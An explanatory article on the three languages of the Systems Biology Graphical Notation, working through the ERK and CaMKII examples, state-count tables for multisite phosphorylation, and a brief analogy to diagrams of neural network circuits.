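# The three SBGN languages and what they suggest for diagrams of neural network circuits

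## What is SBGN, and why does it have three languages?

The Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN) is a standard for drawing diagrams of what molecules do to one another inside living cells. It has a set of symbols, each with one fixed meaning, and rules for connecting them, much like the shared symbols electrical engineers use for resistors and switches. Systems biology studies how the parts of a cell work together as a network. Biochemists, modellers and computer scientists began the project in 2005 and released the notation in stages in 2008 and 2009.

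SBGN has three languages. Process Description (PD) shows how molecules change from one state to another. Entity Relationship (ER) gives the rules by which molecules influence each other's interactions and changes of state. Activity Flow (AF) shows which biological activities raise or lower which others. A biologist has to choose one of the three before starting to draw a mechanism in SBGN.

### One arrow, eight meanings

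Biologists rely heavily on diagrams to explain things. A textbook page on how a cell responds to a hormone will usually show the names of molecules in boxes with arrows between them, but the arrows can be ambiguous. An arrow from A to B might mean that A turns into B, that A switches B on, or that A speeds up the production of B. A specialist can usually guess the right meaning from knowing the biology, but the newcomers who need the diagram can't.

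When the founders of SBGN presented the notation in August 2009, they gave examples of how inconsistent existing diagrams were. In one chart about cyclin, a protein that helps control when a cell divides, a single arrow symbol had eight different meanings. They also found nine different symbols in the literature for the same meaning. Finally, they showed side by side five published drawings of the MAP kinase cascade, a chain of reactions that passes signals from the surface of a cell towards its nucleus.

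Those five drawings run from vague to detailed. The vaguest shows only that certain molecules have something to do with each other. The next shows which molecule influences which, another adds the direction of the effect, and another adds the kind of biochemical effect. The most detailed shows chemical reactions and uses the same style of arrowhead for producing a molecule, speeding up a reaction and blocking one.

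A fixed set of symbols would keep the arrowhead from having so many meanings. But the five drawings would still differ, because the people who drew them knew different amounts of the biochemistry, or wanted to show different amounts of it. This is the main reason SBGN has more than one language.

The founders chose these examples themselves and had a standard to promote, so the examples don't show how common the confusion was. Still, the complaint had support elsewhere. *Conceptual Modeling in Systems Biology Fosters Empirical Findings*, a paper on modelling the life cycle of messenger RNA, repeats examples from Hiroaki Kitano, the systems biologist who initiated SBGN, of an arrow with four possible meanings. It shares his concern that such ambiguity becomes a major problem as systems get bigger. It is also hard for software to check a diagram for mistakes if the same line may mean several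 things.

### Where the notation came from

Biochemistry textbooks had shown inputs turning into outputs for about sixty years before SBGN, and wall charts of metabolism, the chemistry by which cells build up and break down molecules, took this style as far as hand drawing allowed. In 1999 Kurt Kohn of the US National Cancer Institute published his Molecular Interaction Maps, which had a grammar as well as a list of symbols and showed each kind of molecule only once. Kitano and others developed formal process diagrams, which were used in the drawing program CellDesigner.

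None of these became a common standard. The founders say this is because the earlier efforts stopped at proposing a notation or building it into a program, and nobody did the slow work of getting a community to agree. Several founders had learned this from SBML, a file format for exchanging computer models of cells.

SBGN was a community project from the start. According to a press release from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, *Launch of the first standard graphical notation for biology* (2009), Kitano initiated it in 2005, Nicolas Le Novère and Michael Hucka coordinated it, and the collaborators came from 30 laboratories. PD came out first, in 2008, under the name Process Diagram. The summary of that first specification, *Systems Biology Graphical Notation* (2008), describes a limited set of symbols and a grammar simple enough for high schools. ER and AF followed in September 2009.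 PD draws on CellDesigner and similar process diagrams, ER draws mainly on Kohn's maps, and AF standardizes the arrow diagrams that biologists already drew for signalling and gene regulation.

The founders planned to develop each language gradually, in levels. Each level contains the features that people agree are enough for a reasonable range of tasks, and contentious features are left for later levels. Progress has been slow. *Systems biology graphical notation* (Balci, Rougny and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current form of PD, which is still Level 1, Version 2.1.

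### What counts in a map, and what doesn't

An SBGN diagram is a mathematical graph, a set of points (nodes) connected by lines (edges). A node in SBGN is usually a labeled shape, which might stand for a protein or a reaction. An edge with a direction, such as an arrow, is called an arc. A glyph is a symbol with a fixed meaning in one SBGN language, and arcs have glyphs too. In PD, a line ending in a solid arrowhead means production, one ending in a small circle means catalysis (speeding up a reaction), and one ending in a bar means inhibition. The old drawing used the same arrowhead for all three. A map is one diagram drawn in one SBGN language, as in "a PD map".

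The relative positions of nodes, their colours and the thickness of lines don't affect the meaning of an SBGN map. The founders had practical reasons for this. Photocopiers lose colours, thick and thin lines look the same when a page is shrunk, and few people can keep their shades consistent when drawing by hand. To illustrate the rule, they drew their main example in two different styles and arrangements, which count as the same map. Balci and colleagues extend the rule to size, so the symbol for a reaction may be bigger than the symbol for a protein without changing the map's meaning.

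Placing a node inside a region does carry meaning, however. If a molecule's node belongs to the outlined region for the nucleus, the molecule is in the nucleus, and two nodes with the same label in different regions stand for different things. PD also uses a shaded band to mark a node that appears more than once, although the choice of shade is free. A bad layout can also break the rules, even though a good one adds no meaning. For instance, edges in a PD map may not lie on top of each other.

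### One protein in three maps

The founders' main example uses some terms from biology. A protein is a large molecule made of a folded chain of smaller units called amino acids, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. An enzyme is a molecule, nearly always a protein, that speeds up a particular chemical reaction without being used up in it. Phosphorylation is the attachment of a phosphate group, a small cluster of atoms, to a particular site on a protein. Cells use it as a kind of switch, because a protein often behaves differently with the phosphate attached. A kinase is an enzyme that attaches phosphates. The phosphate normally comes from a small molecule called ATP, which becomes ADP when it loses one.

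Molecules can also stick to each other without forming the strong bonds that hold a single molecule together. The result is called a complex, and its molecules can separate again. An inhibitor is a molecule that reduces or stops some activity, often by binding to an enzyme.

ERK is a protein near the end of the MAP kinase cascade. In that cascade, a protein called RAS sets off the phosphorylation of RAF, RAF phosphorylates MEK, and MEK phosphorylates ERK at two amino acids, a threonine and a tyrosine. Each can carry a phosphate or not, so ERK has four forms: with no phosphate, with one on the threonine only, with one on the tyrosine only, or with both. The drug U0126 binds to MEK and stops it from phosphorylating ERK. All three maps show this same biology, so any difference between them must come from the notation.

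In PD, each of the four forms of ERK has its own node, with phosphorylation steps between them. MEK catalyses these steps. U0126 blocks them by binding free MEK in a complex, so the diagram needs no inhibition arc.

An ER map shows ERK once, with its two sites marked, and includes the rules that connect MEK and U0126 to the phosphorylation of those sites.

In AF, the activity of U0126 lowers the activity of MEK, and the activity of MEK raises the activity of ERK.

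The PD map shows the forms of ERK with one phosphate, so a reader can use it to check whether ERK can carry just one. The ER map is better for finding everything that acts on ERK, because all of it meets at one node. The AF map is the fastest way to find out what happens to ERK after a dose of U0126, but it doesn't show that phosphates are involved.

### Three projections of one body of knowledge

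The founders called the three languages "projections" of the same underlying biological information, and the word also appears on the SBGN website. An architect's floor plan of a house leaves out heights and the side view leaves out the room layout, but both are accurate. Each SBGN language similarly leaves out some true information on purpose, so that people can read the drawing.

Each SBGN language leaves some things out because a protein has many properties that affect how it behaves towards other molecules. A single diagram of every possible reaction and interaction is usually, in the founders' words, "an incomprehensible jumble". Earlier notations avoided this by showing only what their own users needed. SBGN is also selective, but it fixes in advance what each kind of map will leave out. According to the 2009 press release, a single language able to express everything would also have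 grown too large and complicated. The founders had semantic reasons, too, for not merging the three languages into one.

The specifications make it fairly clear what each language gives up. Sorokin, Le Novère and colleagues (2015), in *Systems Biology Graphical Notation*, describe ER as a view of all the relationships that an entity takes part in, regardless of time, so ER diagrams don't show the order of events. AF, as specified by Mi, Schreiber and colleagues (2015) in *Systems Biology Graphical Notation*, leaves out how an influence comes about, which in many cases nobody knows. PD keeps both the order and the mechanism, but its diagrams need more nodes.

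The languages also suit different kinds of mathematical model. *Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling in Biology* pairs PD with chemical kinetics models, which calculate how fast reactions run; ER with rule-based models; and AF with qualitative models, which track what goes up or down without exact quantities. So the choice of language depends partly on how the biologist plans to use the map.

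*Translation of SBGN maps* presents the languages as three levels of abstraction of the same knowledge, rather than as projections. This suggests a stack with the most detailed map at the bottom and the least detailed on top, where one should be able to make each higher map by removing detail from the one below. Two projections, however, can each contain something that the other lacks, as the floor plan and the side view do.

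SBGN's founders class both PD and ER as mechanistic, and hold that a reader can translate either one into biochemical events without ambiguity. They class AF as conceptual and say it leaves the biochemistry open. By this account, AF is more abstract than the other two, but PD and ER look more like two views of the same thing.

To justify asking biologists to learn three notations, the founders pointed to engineering, where people already use block diagrams alongside circuit diagrams. They also pointed to software design, where the Unified Modeling Language has separate diagrams for the parts of a program and for the states it passes through. These examples are decent evidence that a profession can use several notations, but weaker evidence that biologists would, since many of them were happy with informal arrows. To make learning easier, the languages share a symbol wherever they share a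 concept, although the founders admitted that the overlap is very limited.

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar choice. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical settings learned in training. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the network's activity that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a set of features and connections that together produce a behaviour of the network. A large network has too many features and connections to draw them all legibly, so a researcher drawing a circuit has to decide what to leave out. They might keep the individual features that were active on one input, the rules by which features affect each other across many inputs, or only a summary of what whole groups of features do.

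## What does a Process Description map show, and why does it grow so fast?

A Process Description (PD) map shows how molecules turn into other molecules or into other forms of themselves. Balci and colleagues compare it to plumbing. Each kind of molecule is a tank of fluid, and each reaction is a valve with pipes leading in from some tanks and out to others. The level in another tank can open the valve wider, as an enzyme would, or close it, as an inhibitor would. The rules of PD assume that every tank holds some amount of fluid and every valve has a flow rate, but the map doesn't give their values.

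Version 2.1 of the specification added no glyphs and changed little about how people draw these maps. The editors sorted the rules into requirements ("must") and recommendations ("should"), corrected the table of which arcs may join which nodes, and clarified how to write the number of molecules a reaction uses. They also now advise against writing a protein site's name outside the site's symbol. Version 2.0 had made bigger changes, including a way to group similar molecules and a tidier way to link one map to another. Maps that followed the older Level 1 rules should still be valid.

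### Pools and their states

Most of the large nodes in a PD map stand for entity pools. An entity pool is all the molecules of one kind in one state, which PD treats as indistinguishable. The map's author decides how finely to divide molecules into pools, so a pool might contain every copy of a protein or only the copies with a phosphate at a certain site.

A node's shape shows what kind of thing is in the pool. A rounded rectangle is a macromolecule, a large molecule made of a chain of similar units, such as a protein or starch. A circle is a simple chemical like ATP. A rectangle with cut corners is a complex, and two stacked copies of a shape mean several near-identical molecules bound together. An ellipse is something whose type is unknown or doesn't matter for the map.

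State variables distinguish the forms of one molecule. Each one records a property, such as whether a particular site carries a phosphate, and appears as a small capsule on the border of the node. The text in the capsule gives the value, then an @ sign, then the name. "P@Y" on ERK means that there is a phosphate on the tyrosine, which biochemists abbreviate as Y. A capsule with a name but no value means that the site is empty, which SBGN's 2012 user manual for PD distinguishes from not knowing what is there. State variables can also record other properties. For example, a membrane channel might have one with the value "open" or "closed".

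Compartments, such as the nucleus, have thick borders. Calcium inside one of the cell's internal stores and calcium in the surrounding fluid are separate pools, so a process has to move calcium between them. Compartments may overlap on the page to save space or look more realistic, but this doesn't mean one is inside the other.

A few molecules, especially ATP, take part in so many reactions that a single node for each would have lines running to it from all over the map. PD allows authors to repeat a node if they put a clone marker, the shaded band, on every copy. Clones of nodes that can have state variables, such as proteins, also need a label in the band, because it is hard to see at a glance that two nodes with many capsules are the same. Balci and colleagues recommend using clones sparingly. Clones reduce crossing lines, but they add nodes and leave the reader to reconnect the network.

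### Processes and arcs

Material moves from one pool to another only through a process node. Consumption arcs connect the process to the pools it uses up, and production arcs connect it to the pools it makes. A modulation arc runs from a pool to a process and shows that the pool affects how fast the process goes without being used up by it.

| Symbol | Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Small square | Material changes form or moves |
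| Association | Filled circle | Molecules bind to each other |
| Dissociation | Two concentric circles | A complex comes apart |
| Consumption | Plain line | The process uses up this pool |
| Production | Filled arrowhead | The process adds to this pool |
| Modulation | Empty diamond | The pool affects the rate, in an unknown or variable direction |
| Stimulation | Empty arrowhead | The pool speeds up the process |
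| Catalysis | Empty circle | The pool speeds up the process by lowering the energy needed to start it |
| Inhibition | Bar | The pool slows the process |
| Necessary stimulation | Bar, then an open arrowhead | The process can't happen without the pool |

(Balci and colleagues write of six modulation arcs but name only these five.)

The choice between arcs can depend on biological details. Nicotine opens one of its receptors at high concentrations, but at low concentrations it can make the receptor unresponsive without opening it, so its arc ends in a diamond, which doesn't specify whether the effect is stimulation or inhibition. Calcium leaves one of the cell's internal stores through a channel, and none flows if the channel is missing. An ordinary stimulation arc would be wrong because it would suggest that calcium still flows slowly without the channel.

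Some rules about arcs also make a map larger. A process may have at most one catalysis arc, so if two enzymes can carry out the same reaction, the author has to draw the reaction twice. A reversible reaction can be a single square with production arcs on both sides, but only if nothing affects one direction differently from the other. Otherwise the map needs two squares so that the reader can tell which direction a modulation arc refers to.

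### Drawing ERK and its inhibitor

The founders' example of ERK, MEK and the drug U0126 uses only a few of these symbols. It includes four rounded rectangles labelled ERK, one for each form of the protein, from unphosphorylated to fully phosphorylated. Each rectangle has one capsule for the tyrosine and one for the threonine.

The map also needs four squares, one for each phosphorylation step. Two lead from the bare form of ERK, one to the form with a phosphate on the tyrosine and one to the form with a phosphate on the threonine. The other two lead from those forms, one from each, to the form with both phosphates. A line with an empty circle at the end runs from MEK to each square, because MEK catalyses all four steps.

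Balci and colleagues recommend that each process be a balanced reaction, so a careful author would also show the source of the phosphates by having each square consume ATP and produce ADP. Each square then has five arcs, for a total of 20. Many authors would leave out the ATP, as one of the specification's small examples does.

U0126 goes in a circle because it is a simple chemical. Lines run from U0126 and MEK to a filled circle, the symbol for association. An arrow runs from the filled circle to a new node, the complex of U0126 and MEK. If the drug can come off, the map needs a dissociation as well. SBGN's *Process Description FAQs* also allow a single reversible square for binding and unbinding, as long as nothing modulates either direction.

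The completed map has no inhibition arc, so the reader has to work out that U0126 inhibits the phosphorylation of ERK. The association process binds U0126 to free MEK in a complex, and only free MEK has catalysis arcs to the four phosphorylation steps. Adding more U0126 therefore leaves less free MEK and slows the phosphorylation of ERK, a mechanism called inhibition by sequestration.

PD also allows a bar from U0126 to each of the four squares instead of the complex, but this would hide how the drug works. Drawing both would wrongly suggest that U0126 slows the reactions in some way besides binding MEK. Because a PD map can show inhibition without bars, a reader who looks only for bars will miss some of it, and so might software that translates PD into Activity Flow (AF).

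A PD map's detail also lets it be wrong in ways that a vaguer diagram couldn't be. *Phase plane dynamics of ERK phosphorylation* (Shvartsman, McFann and colleagues, 2023) describes MEK as adding the phosphates in strict order, first to the tyrosine and then to the threonine. If so, MEK never makes the form of ERK with a phosphate on the threonine alone. That form could still arise if another enzyme removed the tyrosine's phosphate first, but a map of MEK's action alone should have three pools of ERK and two phosphorylation steps.

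MEK has to bind ERK to phosphorylate it. After adding the first phosphate, it can either release ERK or stay bound and add the second. For normal MEK in a test tube, Shvartsman and colleagues estimated an 81% chance that it releases ERK before adding the second phosphate. Even the corrected map can't show these two routes separately, because it uses only catalysis arcs. Showing them requires drawing the complexes of MEK and ERK, which takes the map from four pools and two processes (counting MEK, but not ATP or the drug) to six pools and six one-way processes. So a PD map can grow even if the number of phosphorylation sites stays the same.

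### Counting the pools and processes

The map grows much faster when a protein has more sites. Suppose a protein has n sites, and each can carry a phosphate or not, regardless of the others. Each added site doubles the number of forms, so one site gives two forms, two sites give four, and n sites give 2ⁿ. Each form is a different state of the protein and needs its own pool.

Each phosphorylation process adds a phosphate to one empty site. The other n − 1 sites can be in any of 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, so each site needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ processes. With n sites, the map needs n·2ⁿ⁻¹ phosphorylation processes in total.

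For two sites, the pools and processes are like the corners and sides of a square. For three, they are like the corners and edges of a cube, with eight pools and 12 processes. This exponential growth in the number of states is called combinatorial explosion.

If the sites have to gain their phosphates in a fixed order, the count is much smaller. The protein goes through a single line of forms, with no phosphates, then one, and so on up to n, which makes n + 1 pools and n processes.

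| Sites | Pools, independent sites | Processes, independent sites | Pools, fixed order | Processes, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 512 | 2,304 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 11 | 10 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 524,288 | 17 | 16 |

*Algebra, Geometry and Topology of ERK Kinetics* (Marsh, Dufresne and colleagues, 2022) gives the same formula for the number of states and adds that n sites can fill up in n! different orders (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). ERK has two sites, so there are two routes from the bare form to the full one. Ten independent sites would give 3,628,800 routes.

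Proteins with this many sites exist. Varedi, Ventura and colleagues (2010) report in *Multisite Phosphorylation Provides an Effective and Flexible Mechanism for Switch-Like Protein Degradation* that the number of phosphorylation sites observed on one protein ranges from one to over 100. The retinoblastoma protein, which helps control when human cells divide, has 16 sites of one type. Sic1, a yeast protein that delays DNA copying, has nine.

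The sites on some proteins fill in a fixed order. Varedi and colleagues give the example of a catenin on which one kinase fills three sites in sequence, so it needs only four pools. But they also cite evidence that eight of Sic1's nine sites may fill in a largely random order. The smaller numbers in the table don't apply to a map that shows every form of Sic1.

The map can be smaller if it doesn't matter which sites have phosphates. The cell destroys Sic1 once at least six of its sites have them, and the number of phosphates may matter more than their positions. An author could give Sic1 a single state variable for the number of phosphates and draw ten pools instead of 512, but the reader could no longer see which sites have phosphates. Balci and colleagues do much the same in their map of the MAP kinase cascade, where the forms of ERK have a blank, a "P" or a "2P".

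The table covers only the addition of phosphates by kinases, but cells also remove them, using enzymes called phosphatases. PD requires separate processes for addition and removal, so ten independent sites need 10,240 processes. Binding partners and compartments also multiply the number of pools. If ERK can be inside or outside the nucleus in each of its four forms, it has eight pools. Phosphorylation then takes four processes on each side, and moving each form into the nucleus takes four more. The total is 12, the same as adding a third site would give.

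Schreiber and Czauderna (2022), in *Design considerations for representing systems biology information*, find that drawing a map symbol by symbol works well for 20 to 30 glyphs but becomes tedious with several dozen or hundreds. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but both authors have plenty of experience from helping to develop SBGN and its software. By that standard, a protein with three independent sites is already about as much as one can comfortably draw, since its pools and processes total 20 before any enzymes or ATP are added. A fourth site raises the total to 48.

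Schreiber and Czauderna describe a partial remedy called SBGN Bricks, which are ready-made pieces of map for common events such as phosphorylation. The person drawing the map places the pieces, merges the nodes they share and changes the labels. This saves drawing work, but the reader still has just as many symbols to read.

### Why each fact needs so many copies

An author can't avoid the explosion by showing only the sites that matter for each reaction, because PD requires every node for the same protein to have the same state variables. SBGN sums up the rule as "once a variable, always a variable".

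A second restriction greatly worsens the effect of the first. Each state variable must have one definite value, so an author can't write "any", "A or B", or "not A". If MEK could phosphorylate ERK's tyrosine whether or not the threonine had a phosphate, a PD map would need two processes to show that single fact, one for each state of the threonine. With ten sites, the same kind of fact about one site would need 512 processes. The formula follows because there are n such facts, one for each site, and the map needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ processes to show each of them.

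Balci and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction makes some biology hard to draw, but say it is necessary to keep every path through a map true. Without the restriction, one node could stand for ERK with an empty tyrosine and "any" threonine. A reader could then follow an arrow into this node from a form without a phosphate on the threonine, and follow another arrow out to a form with one, even though nothing on the map had added the phosphate.

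*Statistical Techniques Complement UML When Developing Domain Models of Complex Dynamical Biosystems* approaches this from software modelling and points to hubs, the molecules with the most connections, as a case where having to draw every state is a problem. In the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a modeller can instead draw one entity with several activities and attach a condition to each. Entity Relationship (ER) avoids the explosion in a similar way, by showing each molecule and each rule only once.

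PD has two ways to loosen the rule. One is to use plain labels instead of state variables, naming a node "ERK-YP", for example, so that the author can mention only the sites of interest. But "YP" is then just a string of letters, and neither a reader nor a program can be sure that it means a phosphate.

The other is the equivalence operator, a circle with three horizontal bars that groups several pools into one general pool. In one of the specification's examples, three closely related forms of cholesterol all set off the same events. The operator feeds the three forms into one general pool, so the events appear once instead of three times.

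This works well when several molecules behave alike, but it can't remove the explosion for a protein like ERK. To draw tyrosine and threonine phosphorylation only once each, an author would need one general pool for all ERK with an empty tyrosine and another for all ERK with an empty threonine. ERK with both sites empty would belong in both pools, but general pools aren't allowed to overlap, because some reactions would then be counted twice.

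### Leaving things out of one map

An author can also simplify a PD map with an omitted process, a square with two slanted lines in it. It stands for any number of steps that the author knows about but has chosen not to draw. For instance, an omitted process could connect bare ERK directly to ERK with both phosphates, leaving out the forms in between. The map doesn't store the missing steps, so a reader can't recover them from it.

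An uncertain process, drawn as a square with a question mark inside, may not exist. The symbol lets an author include a suspected step without presenting it as established, and it doesn't hide anything.

A phenotype, drawn as an elongated hexagon, stands for an effect at a different level from the biochemistry, such as muscle contraction in a map of how a nerve signals to a muscle. By using a phenotype, the author doesn't have to draw everything that happens in the muscle. Modulation arcs can lead to a phenotype but no arcs can leave it, so the map can't show what the contraction causes.

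The map also has a symbol called the empty set, a circle with a line through it, for molecules that come from or go to somewhere outside the map. An author can use it to show a cell making a protein without listing all the amino acids that go in.

A submap is a rectangle that hides detail by standing for a separate map, which might be on another page or open when the reader clicks. Small labelled handles on the rectangle show which pools in the main map also appear in the hidden one. In a map by Balci and colleagues of how cells respond to a growth factor, one rectangle contains the whole MAP kinase cascade, with handles for RAS, where the signal goes in, and ERK, where it comes out. The handles don't show direction, so the reader has to work out which way the signal goes from the rest of the map.

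Submaps make the main map easier to read, but they don't reduce the total number of pools. The two maps count as one for naming, so a pool with a clone marker in the main map needs one in the submap too, even if it appears there only once. If a protein has 1,024 forms, moving them to a submap still leaves 1,024 pools to draw.

### What PD is good at, and what it can't show

PD works best when the reader wants to know what turns into what, and in which order. For example, a single process node can show that the sodium-potassium pump uses one ATP to move three sodium ions out of a cell and two potassium ions in, leaving one ADP and one free phosphate. The reader can then check that nothing is missing. A longer map shows which forms a molecule has to pass through on the way to another, as in the chains of reactions by which cells break down sugar.

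The FAQs include a version of this map with a yellow star to show that ATP supplies the pump's energy. Stars like this are welcome, but they have no official meaning and may disappear when someone opens the map in different software.

Other gaps come from how PD handles compartments. Many receptors span a cell's outer membrane, but PD assigns each one to a single compartment, even if the author draws it across the border. A compartment also has no states of its own, so PD can't directly show one splitting in two or merging with another.

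PD also has trouble showing how active a molecule is. Suppose a receptor works weakly on its own and strongly once a hormone has bound to it. A PD map can show the receptor and the hormone forming a complex, with stimulation arcs from both the free receptor and the complex to the next process. But the two arcs look the same, and making one thicker has no meaning in SBGN, so the map doesn't show that the bound receptor is more active than the free one.

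A map's author can add a state variable with the values "active" and "inactive". Balci and colleagues do this for a receptor that switches between the two states by itself, with one drug favouring the active form and another the inactive form. But if both the free and the bound receptor can switch, the map needs four pools for the receptor instead of two.

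## How does an Entity Relationship map avoid that growth, and what does it give up?

An Entity Relationship (ER) map shows each kind of molecule once and adds rules about what can happen to it. Each rule includes only the properties it depends on, so one rule can show that MEK phosphorylates ERK's tyrosine, where a Process Description (PD) map needs two processes.

In *The Entity Relationships of SBGN*, Le Novère (2009) compares each rule to a conclusion from a single experiment or article. Because the rules are independent, a biologist can add a new finding to the map without redrawing the rest.

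### Entities, statements and outcomes

An entity is a class of things that can exist. ER uses the same rounded rectangle for a protein, a gene or a calcium ion because the type makes no difference to the rules. The author can add a small label to show the type. An ER entity stands for a set of separate molecules, each of which can be in a different state, whereas PD treats a pool of molecules like a single body of fluid.

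An ER statement is something that can be true or false, and there are three types. An interaction is drawn as a line with a half-arrowhead at each end. Between A and B, it means that any molecule of A can interact with molecules of B. If the interaction is physical binding, the line also implies that the molecules can separate. An assignment is drawn as an arrow from a value to a state variable. For example, an arrow from "P" to ERK's tyrosine means that the tyrosine can take a phosphate. A phenotype is an observable effect, such as a stronger connection between nerve cells.

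An outcome is a black dot on an interaction or assignment and stands for the cases in which that statement holds. A dot on the tyrosine assignment stands for every ERK molecule with a phosphate on its tyrosine, whether or not it also has one on its threonine or is bound to something else. For a protein with ten independent sites, one such dot covers 512 of the pools in a PD map.

An outcome, drawn as a dot, can start another rule, such as "when ERK's tyrosine has a phosphate, then...". Each dot can start only one rule, so a statement with three separate consequences needs three dots. No influence can point at a dot, because the dot stands for molecules for which the statement is already true.

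### What each influence means

An influence is an arc from an entity or outcome to a statement or another influence. Sorokin and colleagues define exactly what each type of influence means. In this table, E is the source of the arc and R is the relationship it points to.

| Influence | The arc ends in | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation | Empty diamond | If E exists, R gets stronger or weaker |
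| Stimulation | Empty arrowhead | If E exists, R gets stronger or more likely |
| Absolute stimulation | Two empty arrowheads | If E exists, R always happens |
| Necessary stimulation | Bar, then an open arrowhead | R happens only if E exists |
| Inhibition | Bar | If E exists, R gets weaker or less likely |
| Absolute inhibition | Double bar | If E exists, R never happens |

With a necessary stimulation, R can't happen without E, but E doesn't guarantee R. With an absolute stimulation, E guarantees R, but R might also happen without E.

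Map authors can combine conditions with the logical operators AND, OR and NOT. A necessary stimulation or an absolute inhibition overrides any other influence on the same relationship. But if an ordinary stimulation and an ordinary inhibition act on the same assignment, the map doesn't show which is stronger. Two rules could also contradict each other, and Sorokin and colleagues suggest that truth tables could find such conflicts.

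An entity stands for many molecules, so a rule about how a protein acts on its own kind could be ambiguous. The label "cis" means the rule applies within one molecule or complex, and "trans" means it applies between different ones. For example, a kinase has a cis influence on its own site if each molecule phosphorylates itself, and a trans influence if it phosphorylates only other copies.

### Drawing ERK once

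An ER map of the example needs three entities, ERK, MEK and the drug U0126. ERK has two state variables, one for the tyrosine and one for the threonine, and each has an assignment of "P". A stimulation arc runs from MEK to each assignment.

An interaction connects U0126 to MEK. Two outcomes on this interaction each lead to an absolute inhibition of one of MEK's stimulation arcs, so the inhibitions are influences on influences. They are labeled "cis" because the drug stops only the MEK molecules it is bound to. The inhibition is therefore visible in the ER map, whereas a reader of the PD map has to infer it.

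With two sites, ER saves little space, since two assignments replace four phosphorylation processes. The saving grows with the number of sites because n independent sites need only n assignments. Ten sites need ten assignments in ER and 5,120 phosphorylation processes in PD. Le Novère gives the example of a growth factor receptor with 12 sites, each with its own binding partner. PD needs 4,096 nodes for the receptor's states and another 4,096 for its complexes. In ER, the receptor is a single node with 12 assignments and 12 partners.

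If MEK always phosphorylates the tyrosine first, the PD map shrinks from four pools of ERK to three. The ER map grows slightly, because it must include a necessary stimulation, labelled "cis", from the outcome on the tyrosine to the assignment on the threonine.

### When the rules multiply too

ER can avoid the explosion only if most of a protein's properties don't affect each other. Suppose the rate at which each site gains a phosphate depends on k of the other sites and is different for every combination of their states. There are 2ᵏ combinations, so each site needs 2ᵏ rules, and a protein with n sites needs n·2ᵏ. For ten sites, the totals are:

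| Other sites that affect each site | Rules needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 5 | 320 |
| 9 | 5,120 |

If every site depends on all nine others, ER needs as many rules as PD needs processes, because each rule applies to only one state of the protein and is equivalent to a PD process. An ER map is therefore smaller only to the extent that the protein's sites are independent of each other.

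An ER map can sometimes use fewer arcs because its influences have no numbers. An author can draw one arc from each of the k sites to show that it raises or lowers the chance of phosphorylation, which takes n·k arcs in total. However, these arcs leave out the rate for each combination.

What a protein does can also depend on a combination of its sites. The cell destroys the yeast protein Sic1 once at least six of its nine sites have phosphates. The most direct way to draw this in ER is to use an AND operator for each of the 84 possible sets of six sites, then join them all with an OR. As in PD, a single state variable for the number of phosphates would be much simpler but would hide which sites have them.

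### CaMKII and allosteric modulation

The specification's main example is a map of calcium/calmodulin-dependent kinase II (CaMKII), an enzyme in nerve cells. CaMKII helps produce long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of the connection between two cells. Calmodulin is a small protein that binds calcium and then CaMKII.

The map shows a change in voltage across the cell's membrane as a hexagon with two sides curved inwards, ER's symbol for an outside influence, or "perturbing agent". The voltage change stimulates the appearance of calcium, which binds to calmodulin, and calmodulin binds to CaMKII.

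CaMKII can also fold up, which the map shows as a cis interaction between CaMKII and itself. A folded molecule can't phosphorylate others. Calmodulin activates CaMKII by inhibiting this folding.

The inhibition from folding has to point at an influence, in this case CaMKII's stimulation of the assignment of a phosphate, so that it blocks only phosphorylation by the folded molecule. If it pointed at the assignment itself, it would block phosphorylation by every kinase, including CaMKII molecules that aren't folded.

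Only another molecule of the enzyme CaMKII can phosphorylate its threonine at position 286, so the map has a necessary stimulation labelled "trans". That phosphate keeps CaMKII active without calmodulin. A phosphate on the threonine at position 306 makes CaMKII insensitive to calmodulin. This site can't gain a phosphate while calmodulin is bound or while CaMKII is paired with another copy of itself, and the map joins these two conditions with an OR operator.

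CaMKII also phosphorylates glutamate receptors, which detect signals from other nerve cells. The phosphate stimulates the receptors to move to the receiving side of the connection, and their presence there stimulates the phenotype, long-term potentiation.

Calmodulin's effect is an example of allosteric modulation, in which binding at one place on a protein changes how the protein behaves at another. It is hard to show in PD that a bound protein is more active than a free one. SBGN's *Entity Relationship FAQs* give a simple way to show this in ER. CaMKII has a state variable with the value "active", and the outcome of its binding to calmodulin stimulates the assignment of that value. An ordinary stimulation allows some activity without calmodulin, whereas a necessary stimulation would rule it out. Unlike the FAQs, the main map includes the folding that explains the effect.

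The saving is large for CaMKII, which the ER map shows as a single node. Twelve copies join to make the working enzyme, and *Interactions between calmodulin and neurogranin govern the dynamics of CaMKII* puts its number of possible states at more than 18¹², or about a million billion.

However, some of this compactness comes from leaving out detail. The number 18¹² includes nine states of calmodulin, which differ in how much calcium is bound and where, and the ER map doesn't distinguish them. These states matter for predicting how fast reactions happen. According to *Biophysical attributes that affect CaMKII activation*, calcium binds to calmodulin at different rates when the calmodulin is free, bound to CaMKII, or bound to phosphorylated CaMKII, so one rule about calcium binding becomes three. The paper's model also gives each of the nine states its own rate of binding to CaMKII, so one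 rule about that binding becomes nine.

The label "trans" is also rather imprecise, because it means only that one CaMKII molecule acts on another, not that the two must be adjacent in the ring. One of the specification's smaller examples uses a text note to specify that the subunits are adjacent, but such notes aren't part of the map's formal meaning.

### No sequence of events

A reader can start anywhere in an ER map because the map doesn't show events in order. The rule that MEK needs a phosphate on the tyrosine before it can phosphorylate the threonine appears as a condition, and the reader has to infer the order from it, which gets hard when there are many conditions. ER's symbol for time, a circle marked with the Greek letter τ, shows only that an influence takes effect after a delay.

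Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that ER maps are easier to draw than PD maps but harder to read and analyse. Their example is a receptor that binds a growth factor, pairs with another receptor, becomes active and gains phosphates at two sites. The map has two main entities, two interactions, three assignments and four influences, but represents 153 kinds of molecule and complex.

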